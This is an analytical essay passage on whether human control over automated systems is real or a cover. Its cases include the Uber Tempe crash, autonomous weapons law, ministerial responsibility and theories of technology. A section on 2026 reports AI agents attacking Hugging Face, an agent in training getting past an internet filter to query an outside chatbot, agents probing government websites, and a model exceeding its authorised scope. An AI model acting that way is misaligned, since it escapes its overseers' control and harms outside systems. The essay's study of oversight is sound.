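| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent |
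| About 1 | The driver looked up at the road |
| About 0.2 | The car alerted the driver that it was slowing down |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer left |

The car was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 59 metres to stop. So the driver could have stopped in time if she had noticed Herzberg three seconds before the collision. She looked up when the car was less than 20 metres from Herzberg, and it would have covered that distance before she could react.

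She had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She had been driving for 19 minutes, and according to the research Bainbridge cited, a motivated person can keep watching for about half an hour. Her control was at least partly real, because the brake and the steering wheel worked and using them earlier would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

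But Uber had made her attention almost the only safeguard. It had turned off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking. According to *Blind Spot*, its developers had also disabled their own system's emergency manoeuvres because these behaved erratically. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software was not programmed to react to people who cross outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the crew from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the testing unit had no formal safety plan. If two people each look away 10 percent of the time, independently of each other, both will be looking away only 1 percent of the time, though in a car they may well distract each other.

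The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or supervised its drivers, and that both failures contributed to the crash.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

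Elish's idea fits this outcome better than the last six seconds before the crash. The driver had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and she did neglect her job. But Uber's engineers and managers had months to restore the emergency braking, add a second driver or monitor whether drivers were watching. None of them was charged. As long as a person sat at the wheel, Uber could say humans were supervising its cars. That claim was a cover in the sense that the company relied on her attention without taking adequate steps to ensure it.

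### Oversight as a reason to approve the system

A claim of control can also do harm before anything goes wrong, if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green found that the policies depend on people doing things the evidence suggests they mostly can't, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He concluded that such policies give a false sense of security and help governments justify using flawed algorithms.

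Suppose a council is considering benefits software that gets 10 percent of decisions wrong. Councillors approve it because a caseworker will review every decision, and they expect her to catch nine mistakes in ten. That would leave 1,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000. If she catches 40 percent, 6,000 will remain, even if she never overrides a correct decision. The councillors might have rejected the software if they had known this, so the promise of review may have led to worse results than not using the software.

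Green's survey covers what policies require, not how they work in practice, and some offices may review decisions much better than others. But he sensibly wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm, whereas the councillors accepted the caseworker's presence as evidence.

Governments make a similar argument about weapons. Israel told the UN talks in 2018 that it is always people who use weapons, including autonomous ones, and who make the decisions about them. The United States argued the same year that less human involvement might be more appropriate in defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot, because a machine can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Britain said that combining people with machines would improve the accuracy and speed of decisions and could strengthen confidence that armed forces obey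 the law. Each statement makes autonomous weapons sound like a modest extension of something people already control.

*Present futures* (2016) describes how visions of a technology can recruit people to help bring it about, make them comfortable with it before it arrives, or draw attention away from other possibilities. It also notes that debating an uncertain future is a way of trying to shape it. People who have heard for ten years that humans will always be in charge may see less reason to object when the weapons appear.

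Supporters of a ban use the same idea for the opposite purpose. They say a machine can't appreciate the value of a human life, so a weapon without real human control is unacceptable however accurate it is. Talk of human control therefore doesn't favour autonomous weapons by itself, but it does when a speaker defines control so loosely that every weapon has it. We also can't tell from speeches whether any government bought a weapon because of how its diplomats described it.

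Focusing on who chooses and attacks the target may also be a distraction. Someone who insists that a human do this can overlook the software that compiled the target list days earlier. The legal scholar Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, calls human presence in the loop "no guarantee" for this reason. He discusses Project Maven, in which the US military used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Its spokespeople said people reviewed the software's classifications and selected any targets. But Kalpouzos thinks "it is humans who are becoming the ‘killer robots’", because the loop itself changes as people rely more on AI.

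### A fiction in the law of war

Kalpouzos also thinks the law of war depends on a fiction. An army trains a soldier to obey and may send him to his death for the sake of others, yet the law assumes that he keeps his own sense of humanity. Kalpouzos argues that holding individuals criminally liable makes no sense without this fiction.

The fiction that every soldier can act on his conscience plausibly does some good. A soldier who expects a court to assume this has a reason to consult his conscience when an officer orders him to shoot prisoners, and his army has a reason to teach him which orders he must refuse. Some soldiers do refuse, and others know that they could. Many frightened and exhausted soldiers can't act on their conscience, but the assumption helps more soldiers to do so.

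Kalpouzos argues that military technology has long promised armies a *double elevation*. It promises to raise them above the enemy, by letting them kill from a safe distance and with a sense of moral superiority, and above themselves, by replacing fallible human judgement with procedure. In the late 1960s, for example, the United States scattered camouflaged sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. They picked up body heat, engine noise and the smell of urine, and the readings went to screens in Thailand and into the targeting systems of aircraft. Kalpouzos calls the operation a complete failure, but its designers' ambition survived.

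If an officer sees only a mark on a screen and a recommendation to strike, a court can still assume that she has a conscience, but she has no information to apply it to. The fiction then no longer helps to create judgement and only provides someone to prosecute.

Kalpouzos wants lawyers to resist this by defending a law of war that nobody could turn into code, because applying it takes emotion, imagination and a sense of the situation. He draws on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that a computer without a body, needs and a culture like ours could never grasp what matters in a situation. Kalpouzos adds that AI had so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks. That claim was bold in 2020 and is hard to defend now that AI reviewers find real faults in scientific papers. But his point about liability doesn't depend on it, because a court that convicts the officer assumes that she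 used her own judgement, however good the software is.

### The minister and the department

In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, ministers answer for departments they can't fully know. Suppose a minister has 90,000 staff who each make ten decisions a day that affect someone. If she spent eight hours reviewing the day's 900,000 decisions, she would have about a thirtieth of a second for each. By the earlier tests, her control over any one decision is nominal.

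British law handles this with an open fiction. In 1943 a food manufacturer, Carltona, challenged the government's requisition of its factory, arguing that an official, not the responsible minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each personally. The law therefore treats the official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister must answer for it in Parliament.

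This gives people a reason to build real control. When a member of parliament asks why the department refused a widow's pension, the minister has to reply. She asks the head of pensions, who needs the file, so the office has to keep files. If the answer is embarrassing, she will want to hear about such cases earlier, and she may require officials to report them to her within a week. She can also discipline those who don't. After a few years, she still can't review 900,000 decisions a day, but she is more likely to hear about the worst ones in time to act.

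Sir Thomas Dugdale, the agriculture minister, resigned in 1954 after officials mishandled the sale of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. The home secretary then told Parliament that when an official makes a minor mistake, the minister should accept responsibility and correct it. If an official does something disgraceful without the minister's knowledge, the minister need not defend it but must still account to Parliament for it. So the practice never required ministers to pretend that they knew everything.

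Ministerial responsibility has weaknesses. In 1956, the political scientist Samuel Finer reviewed a century of British government and found that few ministers had resigned over their departments' failings. Whether they did depended largely on the mood of their party. A minister who must answer for what she knows may prefer not to know, and her staff may learn to keep bad news from her. The practice plausibly improves reporting and discipline on balance, but this example doesn't show by how much.

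### Five questions

The following questions are a proposal made here for telling an enabling fiction from a cover. They do not come from Fuller, Slaughter or the literature on human control:

1. Do the people who rely on the claim know its limits?
2. Does making the claim create duties, and the means to carry them out, that make it truer?
3. Who pays when it fails?
4. Would a true description do as well?
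5. Can people withdraw the claim?

Suppose an army says that a human decides on every strike. Its officer receives 60 recommended strikes in an eight-hour shift and has 20 seconds to approve each one. Five percent of the recommendations are wrong, and she stops one wrong strike in ten. Over 100 shifts, the software makes 6,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong. She stops 30 of those and approves the other 270.

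| Question | Strike approved in 20 seconds | Minister's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know the limits? | Officers do, but the public mostly doesn't | Yes, judges and politicians state them openly |
| Does the claim become truer? | No, the officer gets no more time or information | Partly, through files, reporting and discipline |
| Who pays? | People at the target, and perhaps the officer | People the department wrongs, and the minister |
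| Would a true description do as well? | Yes, and probably better | Probably not |
| Can people withdraw it? | With difficulty, once the army depends on the pace | Yes, and Parliament has replaced parts of it |

By Fuller's standard, a claim that people take literally isn't a safe fiction, even if it does good. Someone who hears that a human decides on every strike will probably imagine an officer studying the evidence. If the army knows this and doesn't correct the impression, it is closer to the arms dealer than to the judge. An assessor can check whether people take the claim literally by asking a few who rely on it, such as members of the defence committee, how long they think each approval takes.

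A pretence of control needs duties and means behind it to be an enabling fiction; being harmless isn't enough. Uber made changes after the crash in Tempe. It kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking available while its own system was driving, and it told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reports. But these changes followed a death and an official investigation. The earlier claim that a driver was supervising the car had not led Uber to make supervision work, and Uber weakened supervision for a time by removing the second driver.

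The consequences fall unevenly in both cases in the table. The minister may lose her job, but she knew that when she took it, and she has the power to reorganise the department. The officer might face a court even though she can't change the software or the 20 seconds. A fiction can give the public someone to question where there would otherwise be a responsibility gap, but it can't make that person guilty, and neither can the advance agreement that Champagne and Tonkens propose.

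The people targeted suffer most from a false claim of human control, and they never agreed to it. Palestine said at UN talks in 2021 that armies would in all probability first test and use autonomous weapons in the Global South. If so, the claim would mostly reassure people who are not at risk from the weapons.

In these strikes, software picks the targets, one in 20 is wrong, and an officer stops a tenth of the mistakes. People who were told this would question whoever accepted the 5 percent error rate, who has the time and authority to change it. The claim that the officer decides leads them to question her instead.

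The minister's case is harder because it arguably needs no fiction. Employers have to pay for many wrongs their staff commit at work, and nobody pretends that the employers committed them. Parliament could likewise require the minister to answer for decisions she didn't make. Much of the practice is indeed a duty of this kind, and a duty is neither true nor false.

However, a more accurate description can also provide an excuse. In 1995, after prisoners had escaped from two English prisons, the home secretary, Michael Howard, said that he was responsible for policy and that the prisons' director general, Derek Lewis, was responsible for running them. Howard dismissed Lewis and stayed in office. His distinction was probably more accurate than the claim that a minister is responsible for everything, but it let the more powerful of the two men decide whether the failure was one of policy or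 management. Holding the minister responsible for everything removes that choice, so it might work better than a more accurate description.

Parliament can also withdraw the claim one piece at a time. For example, the civil servants who head British departments already answer directly to a parliamentary committee for how they spend public money. The army would find it harder to give up its claim about the strikes. If it has cut its targeting staff and promised its troops 60 strikes a shift, it can't easily go back to having people choose the targets, so it has a strong interest in saying that they still do.

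By these answers, the army's claim is a cover, but the army could change that. Sixty checks of four minutes each take four hours, so one officer could finish them within her shift. If she then stopped half of the wrong strikes, 150 wrong strikes would go ahead over 100 shifts instead of 270. The army could also publish how often officers refuse a recommendation, and make the commander who set the pace answer in public for each wrongful death. The statement that a human decides on every strike would still be an exaggeration, but it would begin to work like the minister's responsibility. If the army replies that the targets would escape in four minutes, it is admitting that the software makes most of the decisions, and it should say so.

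## Question what the claim assumes about people and technology

An officer with four minutes for each strike has time to disagree with the software, but it's unclear how much of her judgement is independent of it. She may have learned what a threat looks like from the same kind of images the software was trained on. She sees only what its sensors detect and chooses from the options on its screen.

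Discussions of human control usually assume a person who can step back, reflect and decide, and a tool that serves her purposes. The earlier tests mostly make the same assumption. Critics argue that no such person exists and that technology was never merely a tool. If they are right, better training and slower software may not give people the control they claim to have.

### Two kinds of posthumanism

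Much of the criticism of what the claim assumes about people comes from *critical posthumanism*, which denies that humans are self-contained subjects separate from their technologies. People often confuse it with *transhumanism*, which seeks to enhance humans. Herbrechter explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that transhumanists want to overcome the human condition and tend to think they already know where humanity should go. Critical posthumanists question the existing idea of the human, especially the belief that humans differ in kind from animals and machines.

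A transhumanist might offer the officer a brain implant so that she could assess strikes faster. A critical posthumanist would point out that maps, training and screens already shape her judgement. R. L. Rutsky makes a related point about comic books on the website Critical Posthumanism. Spider-Man has a spider's strength and senses but is otherwise a fairly typical American teenager, so his powers don't change the traditional idea of what a person is.

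Critical posthumanists can still hold people responsible. Herbrechter thinks humans must now make decisions in the interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, and shouldn't "argue themselves out of the picture".

### The human whom the law presupposes

Parsley (2021), in *Automating Authority*, applies this kind of criticism to the law on autonomous weapons. His argument has five steps:

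1. The presence of a human "in the loop" is about to become the test of whether an autonomous weapon is legal.
2. The test presupposes a human untouched by technology, who is inherently capable of conscious and reflective judgement even in a highly automated setting.
3. Lawyers have long relied on this image of human judgement, as the opposite of anything automatic, to explain the law's authority.
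4. Smart technologies and mixed human–machine systems are making the figure practically meaningless just as it becomes the test.
5. Lawyers who keep applying the test therefore risk losing touch with the world they claim to govern, so that the law itself becomes automated.

An inspector who ticks a box because a person is at the screen is much like an officer who approves every strike. Both follow a procedure without judging the case in front of them.

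Parsley takes his alternative partly from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. In the discussion *The Inhuman as the Human* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2024), Parsley says that lawyers treat people as existing before their techniques and standing above them. Stiegler reversed this order with *originary technicity*, his idea that technical processes made human life possible. For example, a judge who looks up an old case relies on memory stored outside any person.

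Stiegler also thought that any technology could be poisonous or curative. It harms people when they lose knowledge and skills to it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and helps them when they actively make it their own. An assessor can apply this standard without believing in a human untouched by technology, by asking whether officers know more or less about targets after a year with the software.

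Parsley's second step fits a bare rule that a human must approve each strike, but it fits more careful proposals less well. Horowitz and Scharre ask for training and testing, which would be unnecessary if they thought people were inherently able to judge. Parsley's fourth step may also go too far. The caseworker who corrects 40 percent of the software's mistakes is still influenced by it, but she changes the results, and her office can measure by how much.

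The same assumption appears outside the law of war. European rules on data protection and AI now assign tasks to "humans", where older public law assigned them to judges, civil servants and other officials with defined duties. A legal scholar calls these figures "new humans" and argues that their authority seems to come simply from not being machines. That criticism is a little overstated for the EU's AI Act, which also requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

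A rule that sets humans against technology can hide differences in power between people. A claimant and the caseworker who denied her benefits are both human, so the rule puts them on the same side. But the claimant's dispute is with the welfare office, whether a person or a program made the decision. She may need a right of appeal more than she needs a person involved in the decision.

### Judgement that people share with machines

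In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Jutta Weber, who studies technology and culture, question how agency, or the capacity to act, is usually divided between people and machines. They treat agency as an effect of particular arrangements of people and machines rather than a fixed quantity that each brings to them. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman quotes the physicist Karen Barad, for whom agency is "the ongoing reconfigurings of the world".

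*Crossing the line*, a Geographical Imaginations blog post about Suchman and Weber's work, includes a press account of an experimental anti-ship missile that a US bomber launched off California in 2013. Pilots directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it cut its link to them, chose among three ships and hit an unmanned freighter. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous, on the grounds that people had a sufficient part in its targeting decisions.

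The engineers decided how the missile would recognise a target, and the pilots sent it towards these ships. Suchman and Weber's account implies that the choice of ship came from the whole arrangement of people and technology. If the link had lasted another minute, the pilots might have been able to choose the ship themselves, although nothing about them would have changed.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles calls an arrangement like this a *cognitive assemblage*. People and devices sense, interpret and decide together, and the decisions of each affect the others. Some of this happens unconsciously, so an operator may be unable to say what influenced her. One of Hayles's examples is the digital assistant, which helps people remember things and find their way, and makes their behaviour more alike.

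In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz uses Hayles's idea to argue that AI-enabled weapons reshape moral judgement by limiting what the operator can think through, what she can know and how long she has to decide. They also steer her reasoning towards speed and efficiency, which suit a computer better than doubt does.

Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let armoured vehicles find and engage targets three times as fast as with manual methods. By the army's account, the software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from and doesn't decide whether any of them are hostile. An army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. But an extra soldier could also suggest turning back, an option the list doesn't include.

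The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* warns against treating this kind of shared agency as a straightforward, solvable problem. Decisions about targets now depend on people in many places and on many connected systems, so improving one screen's design may not help much.

Schwarz's argument is mostly conceptual, but an army could test it. Suppose 100 officers study the same strike files, and half of them see the software's list first. If 40 of the 50 officers without the list ask whether the strike is necessary, but only 15 of the 50 with it do, the list has changed what they think about. That would matter even if both groups approved the same number of strikes.

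### Who should answer when agency is shared

Explaining how people and machines produce an action doesn't settle who should answer for it. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a team of sailors on a US Navy ship used instruments and charts to work out the ship's position. Some took bearings and another plotted them, and nobody did the whole calculation alone. The captain still has to answer if the ship runs aground, because the navy has given her that duty and the authority to change how the team works.

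Suchman and Weber accept this. They want people to recognise that human and machine agency are inseparable in modern war, and to mark out human agency and responsibility in politics, law and ethics. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help. It would suit the case of the patrol drone that killed the farmer, since the designer, the buyer and the commander each contributed to his death. The army would still need to say who must do what.

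A rule can also require a human role without assuming that the person works unaided by technology. Licensing authorities often test a driver's eyesight with her glasses on, and then require her to wear them. If the officer always works with software, her army could likewise test her with the software running, at the real pace and with planted errors, and repeat the test whenever the software changes.

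Parsley could reply that glasses only sharpen what the driver sees, whereas targeting software suggests what to do. That is a good reason to make the officer's test harder than an eye test, but it doesn't make the human role meaningless.

HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, doubts whether humans are autonomous at all, since human autonomy also depends on external factors. But the law may not need people to be autonomous. Lucy's *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* distinguishes agency from autonomy and argues that legal regulation rests on an account of agency. A speed limit, for instance, requires drivers who can understand it and decide whether to obey. It can work even if their wishes come from their upbringing and they are operating a machine.

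In the talk announced in Birkbeck's *Meaningful Inhuman Control*, Parsley makes a more ambitious proposal. He calls for ideas of humanity that don't depend on excluding technology, and for new approaches to evaluation and authority. This is a research programme, and the officer's test is more useful to an official who has to approve a weapon next month.

Some critics also think human control is the wrong thing to demand, or at least not enough. Matilda Arvidsson, who took part in the same discussion as Parsley, says human control has never guaranteed less violence. She thinks technologies of war carry out human purposes all too well.

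In *Il/legal War*, Suchman (2025) would extend meaningful human control to democratic control over whether a country goes to war. An officer could judge every strike carefully in a war that voters would have refused to start. In the volume edited by Bareis and Bächle, she calls the demand for human control over autonomous weapons vital to limiting further automation, but she also thinks that the image of war as governed by reason and control is part of the problem.

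### Whether critics of autonomous weapons idealise people

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller agrees that the debate rests on an imaginary human, but concludes that armies should rely less on human control. He begins with an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a soldier comes across children playing with toy guns and holds his fire because he recognises their game and their mother's fear. Critics of autonomous weapons say that a machine would shoot.

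Heller makes the scene more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. The soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or shoot before he has thought about it.

Heller supports this with psychological research. American military cadets were more likely to mistake tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. In another study, naval officers assessing incoming aircraft in simulations gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Telling people about their biases doesn't reliably help.

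He argues that anyone who supervises a weapon has the same weaknesses and is also prone to automation bias. Warning operators that the machine makes mistakes can also lead to *undertrust*, in which they ignore it when it is right. He cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after ignoring the ship's combat system, which showed that the aircraft was climbing.

Heller writes that when it comes to obeying the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He therefore prefers *meaningful human certification* to meaningful human control. The people who program and activate a weapon make their decisions before the fighting starts, when they are less tired and frightened.

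In a symposium on Heller's article, Schwarz and Renic replied that they know of no criticism of autonomous weapons that depends on humans being good. They say the critics' point is about "compatibility between flawed humans and flawed law". People wrote the laws of war for soldiers who panic, hate and make mistakes, and who can understand what it means to kill someone. Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of turning the soldier into a kind of machine by listing his biases as if they were technical faults.

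They add that he compares real soldiers with imaginary weapons. His evidence for machine vision includes a product said to detect guns with nearly 95 percent certainty, a figure from the maker's promotional video. The product is for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

Even if the figure were accurate, it could mislead. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people in a street carry guns, and the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of armed people and 95 percent of unarmed people. It would identify 19 armed people and 49 unarmed people as armed, so about 72 percent of the people it identifies would be unarmed.

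Schwarz and Renic would judge autonomous weapons by how armies use them. They cite a report on a targeting system that let people approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Some of their doubts about computer vision may soon be out of date, but better vision won't remove this objection, because it is about the pace that armies choose.

A fair comparison would test real soldiers and a real weapon on the same cases, in the conditions where an army intends to use them, but neither article reports such a test. Heller's point about calmer decisions is a good argument for careful testing beforehand, but calm doesn't guarantee a good decision. Uber's managers failed to restore the emergency braking on their test cars even though they had months to consider it calmly.

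Heller rejects the idealised view of people but keeps the claim's assumption about technology. He says autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because they only carry out targeting rules that humans have programmed. Schwarz and Renic object that people will have to train such weapons, not merely program them, and can't know exactly what the weapons will do.

### Technology as a tool

On the *instrumental view*, technology is a neutral means to ends people choose. Schwarz quotes the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's description of this view, in which technologies are tools "standing ready to serve the purposes of users". ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the organisation's law and policy blog, applies the view to weapons. It argues that because people write the software, its instructions embody decision processes that people have defined, even if a person would have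 decided differently.

This view makes it easy to say who is responsible, because if a tool has no purposes of its own, its user must answer for the result. But the view fits a rifle better than a program that learns or makes its own plans. The philosopher David Gunkel, whom Schwarz also quotes, says people now have things "deliberately designed to exceed our control".

Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, recall a dilemma that Suchman described in 2007. The more power software agents have, and the better they can pursue their own interests, the less people can rely on them. Managers face the same problem with employees, but it doesn't arise with simple tools such as hammers.

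In *Questioning Technology* (1999), Feenberg arranges theories of technology by their answers to two questions, whether technology is neutral and whether people control it:

| | People control technology | Technology is autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Instrumental view | Determinism |
| **Technology carries values** | Critical theory | Substantivism |

Determinists think technical progress follows its own course but serves whatever needs people have. Substantivists think it follows its own course and also changes what people value. Feenberg defends critical theory, which holds that technology carries values but that people can change which values it carries.

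### Technology that nobody directs

Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul are the best-known substantivists. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), Heidegger called the instrumental definition correct but thought it missed what sets modern technology apart, a way of seeing everything as stock to order and use. In his examples, a power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supplier of water pressure, and a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather now serves the paper industry's demand for cellulose, whether he knows it or not.

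Heidegger observed that the will to master technology becomes more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. He would probably have seen the demand for human control as a symptom of that will, since people who make it still see technology as something to manage better. An army that counts its officers' approvals per shift is also treating the officers as stock, a resource to be managed. But Heidegger gives an assessor no way to tell a well-run system from a badly run one, since both involve treating the world as stock.

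In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul used the word *technique* for any method that people adopt because it is efficient, whether in a factory, an office or a school. He thought technique was *self-augmenting*, meaning that each new method makes others possible and creates problems that only further methods can solve, so technique grows without anyone deciding that it should. Once someone finds the most efficient method, everyone else has to adopt it or fall behind.

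The company whose programmers used AI to double their pull requests is a good example. Its reviewers couldn't keep up, and automated reviews became far more common. But the process began with an order from the chief technology officer. He could have asked for less, although Ellul would say that competitors would then have forced him to catch up.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) explains how people can lose control of technology without supposing that it has a will. One way is *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For example, a welfare office may buy software to find the people in greatest need, then gradually redefine need as whatever the software can score. The software still serves the office's goal, but only because the office has changed that goal to fit the software.

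Winner's remedy was to temporarily disconnect or dismantle parts of a system so that people could learn what they had come to depend on. The director with the billing agent could do this by running the company without the agent for a day.

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden agrees that nobody directs modern technology, but denies that technique has a direction of its own. Techniques spread into new settings and acquire new functions. For example, the US military developed GPS for navigation and targeting, and banks now use it to timestamp transactions.

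Roden also asks what it would take for something to leave human society altogether. He uses the term *wide human* for the network of people and the animals, tools and institutions that belong to their way of life. A *posthuman* is a descendant of this network that has become able to live and act outside it. An officer with a brain implant would still be part of the network, because she would depend on the army for her implant and her pay.

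When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they still depended on computers that people owned and powered, so they were not posthuman in this sense. An assessor can ask what a system still needs from people, such as electricity, money, chips and repairs, and whether people could refuse to supply it. A system that needs nothing from people is no longer part of the network, and a claim that people control it would be hard to believe.

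Roden thinks we can't know what posthumans would be like, or how to value them, before some exist. That makes it hard to decide in advance whether to allow them. An official who waits for better evidence may get it only after losing the power to act on it.

### How people change a design

Rutsky warns that treating technology as a force of its own can become a kind of determinism that leaves out politics, economics and culture. Feenberg replies to the substantivists that more than one design would usually work, so efficiency alone can't determine the choice, which reflects the interests of whoever had a say.

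One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Between 1816 and 1852, boiler explosions on American steamboats killed or injured thousands of people. Safer boilers were possible but cost more, and owners could point out that passengers kept buying tickets. It took 36 years for the public to change the design, through safety rules that Congress imposed. Engineers then came to treat a boiler that met the rules as simply a proper boiler.

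Users can change a technology too. In the 1980s the French telephone authority gave its customers Minitel terminals, mainly for looking up information. Some users worked out how to send each other messages, and messaging became one of Minitel's most popular uses. Suchman and Weber similarly deny that military automation is an inevitable advance, and they call for people to intervene in the practices that produce it.

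David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such interventions often come late. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*.

Suppose a city allows 100 driverless taxis, which together drive 5 million kilometres a year. Their software has a flaw that causes one serious injury every 20 million kilometres, on average. There is a 78 percent chance that the flaw injures nobody in the first year (*e*^−0.25). If the fleet grows to 10,000 taxis, the city can expect 25 injuries a year, and investigators will probably find the flaw. But by then many residents will have sold their own cars, and a repair that costs $1,000 per taxi will cost $10 million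 in total instead of $100,000.

Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they could easily correct if wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. The city could keep its bus routes running and require taxis that accept software updates. It could also expand the fleet in stages, moving to the next only when the last had produced enough evidence, although a rival city with looser rules might then get the jobs.

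### Whether anyone steered AI in 2026

Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim, suggested by Ellul's view, that competing AI companies cannot stop because whoever stopped would fall behind. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

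OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

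Some of the people in charge also said they wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

However, the pressures Ellul described were also at work. OpenAI began releasing GPT‑6 Astra six days after it resumed its largest training run. Anthropic launched a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced one the following week. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic would no longer promise to pause when it lacked safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026,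 mostly on AI infrastructure. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

So individual companies can stop, at least for weeks, and people inside them decide when. It is much less clear whether anyone steers the industry as a whole. If four companies each had an even chance of pausing and decided independently, all four would pause only about 6 percent of the time. These events therefore count less against Winner and Roden's weaker claim, that nobody directs the whole, than against Ellul's.

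The pauses don't refute Ellul entirely either, because a company may stop only to add the safeguards it needs to continue. Stronger evidence that people steer technology would be a company permanently giving up a profitable capability, or outsiders imposing a change, as Congress did with boilers. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. OpenAI said it would resume the paused training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves that decision with OpenAI.

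## Write human control into a rule

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A binding rule is harder to escape if its wording lets outsiders tell who has broken it. Drafters have to choose how much detail to include, whom to bind, what to forbid outright and what to call the human role. Diplomats have argued over these choices for autonomous weapons since 2014, and the European Union has made them for much civilian AI.

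### One standard or several

The simplest rule sets one standard for every system. For example, *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording covers both a ship's gun and a swarm of drones, and it could apply to weapons nobody has invented yet. However, each army would decide for itself what was appropriate in its context.

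Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that no single standard suits every weapon. They find it too loose to say, as the Dutch government does, that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, because planning helps little if unexpected targets appear. They consider a ban on all autonomy too strict because it would outlaw missile defences that few people have challenged.

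They start from what the human is there to do. Someone must be able to stop the weapon when it goes wrong, courts must be able to hold someone responsible fairly, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives. They then adapt five levels of control from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
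| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve | Planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
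| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | Almost nowhere |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, written as if–then rules about what the weapon does and where and how it operates. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they are reasons to keep the default.

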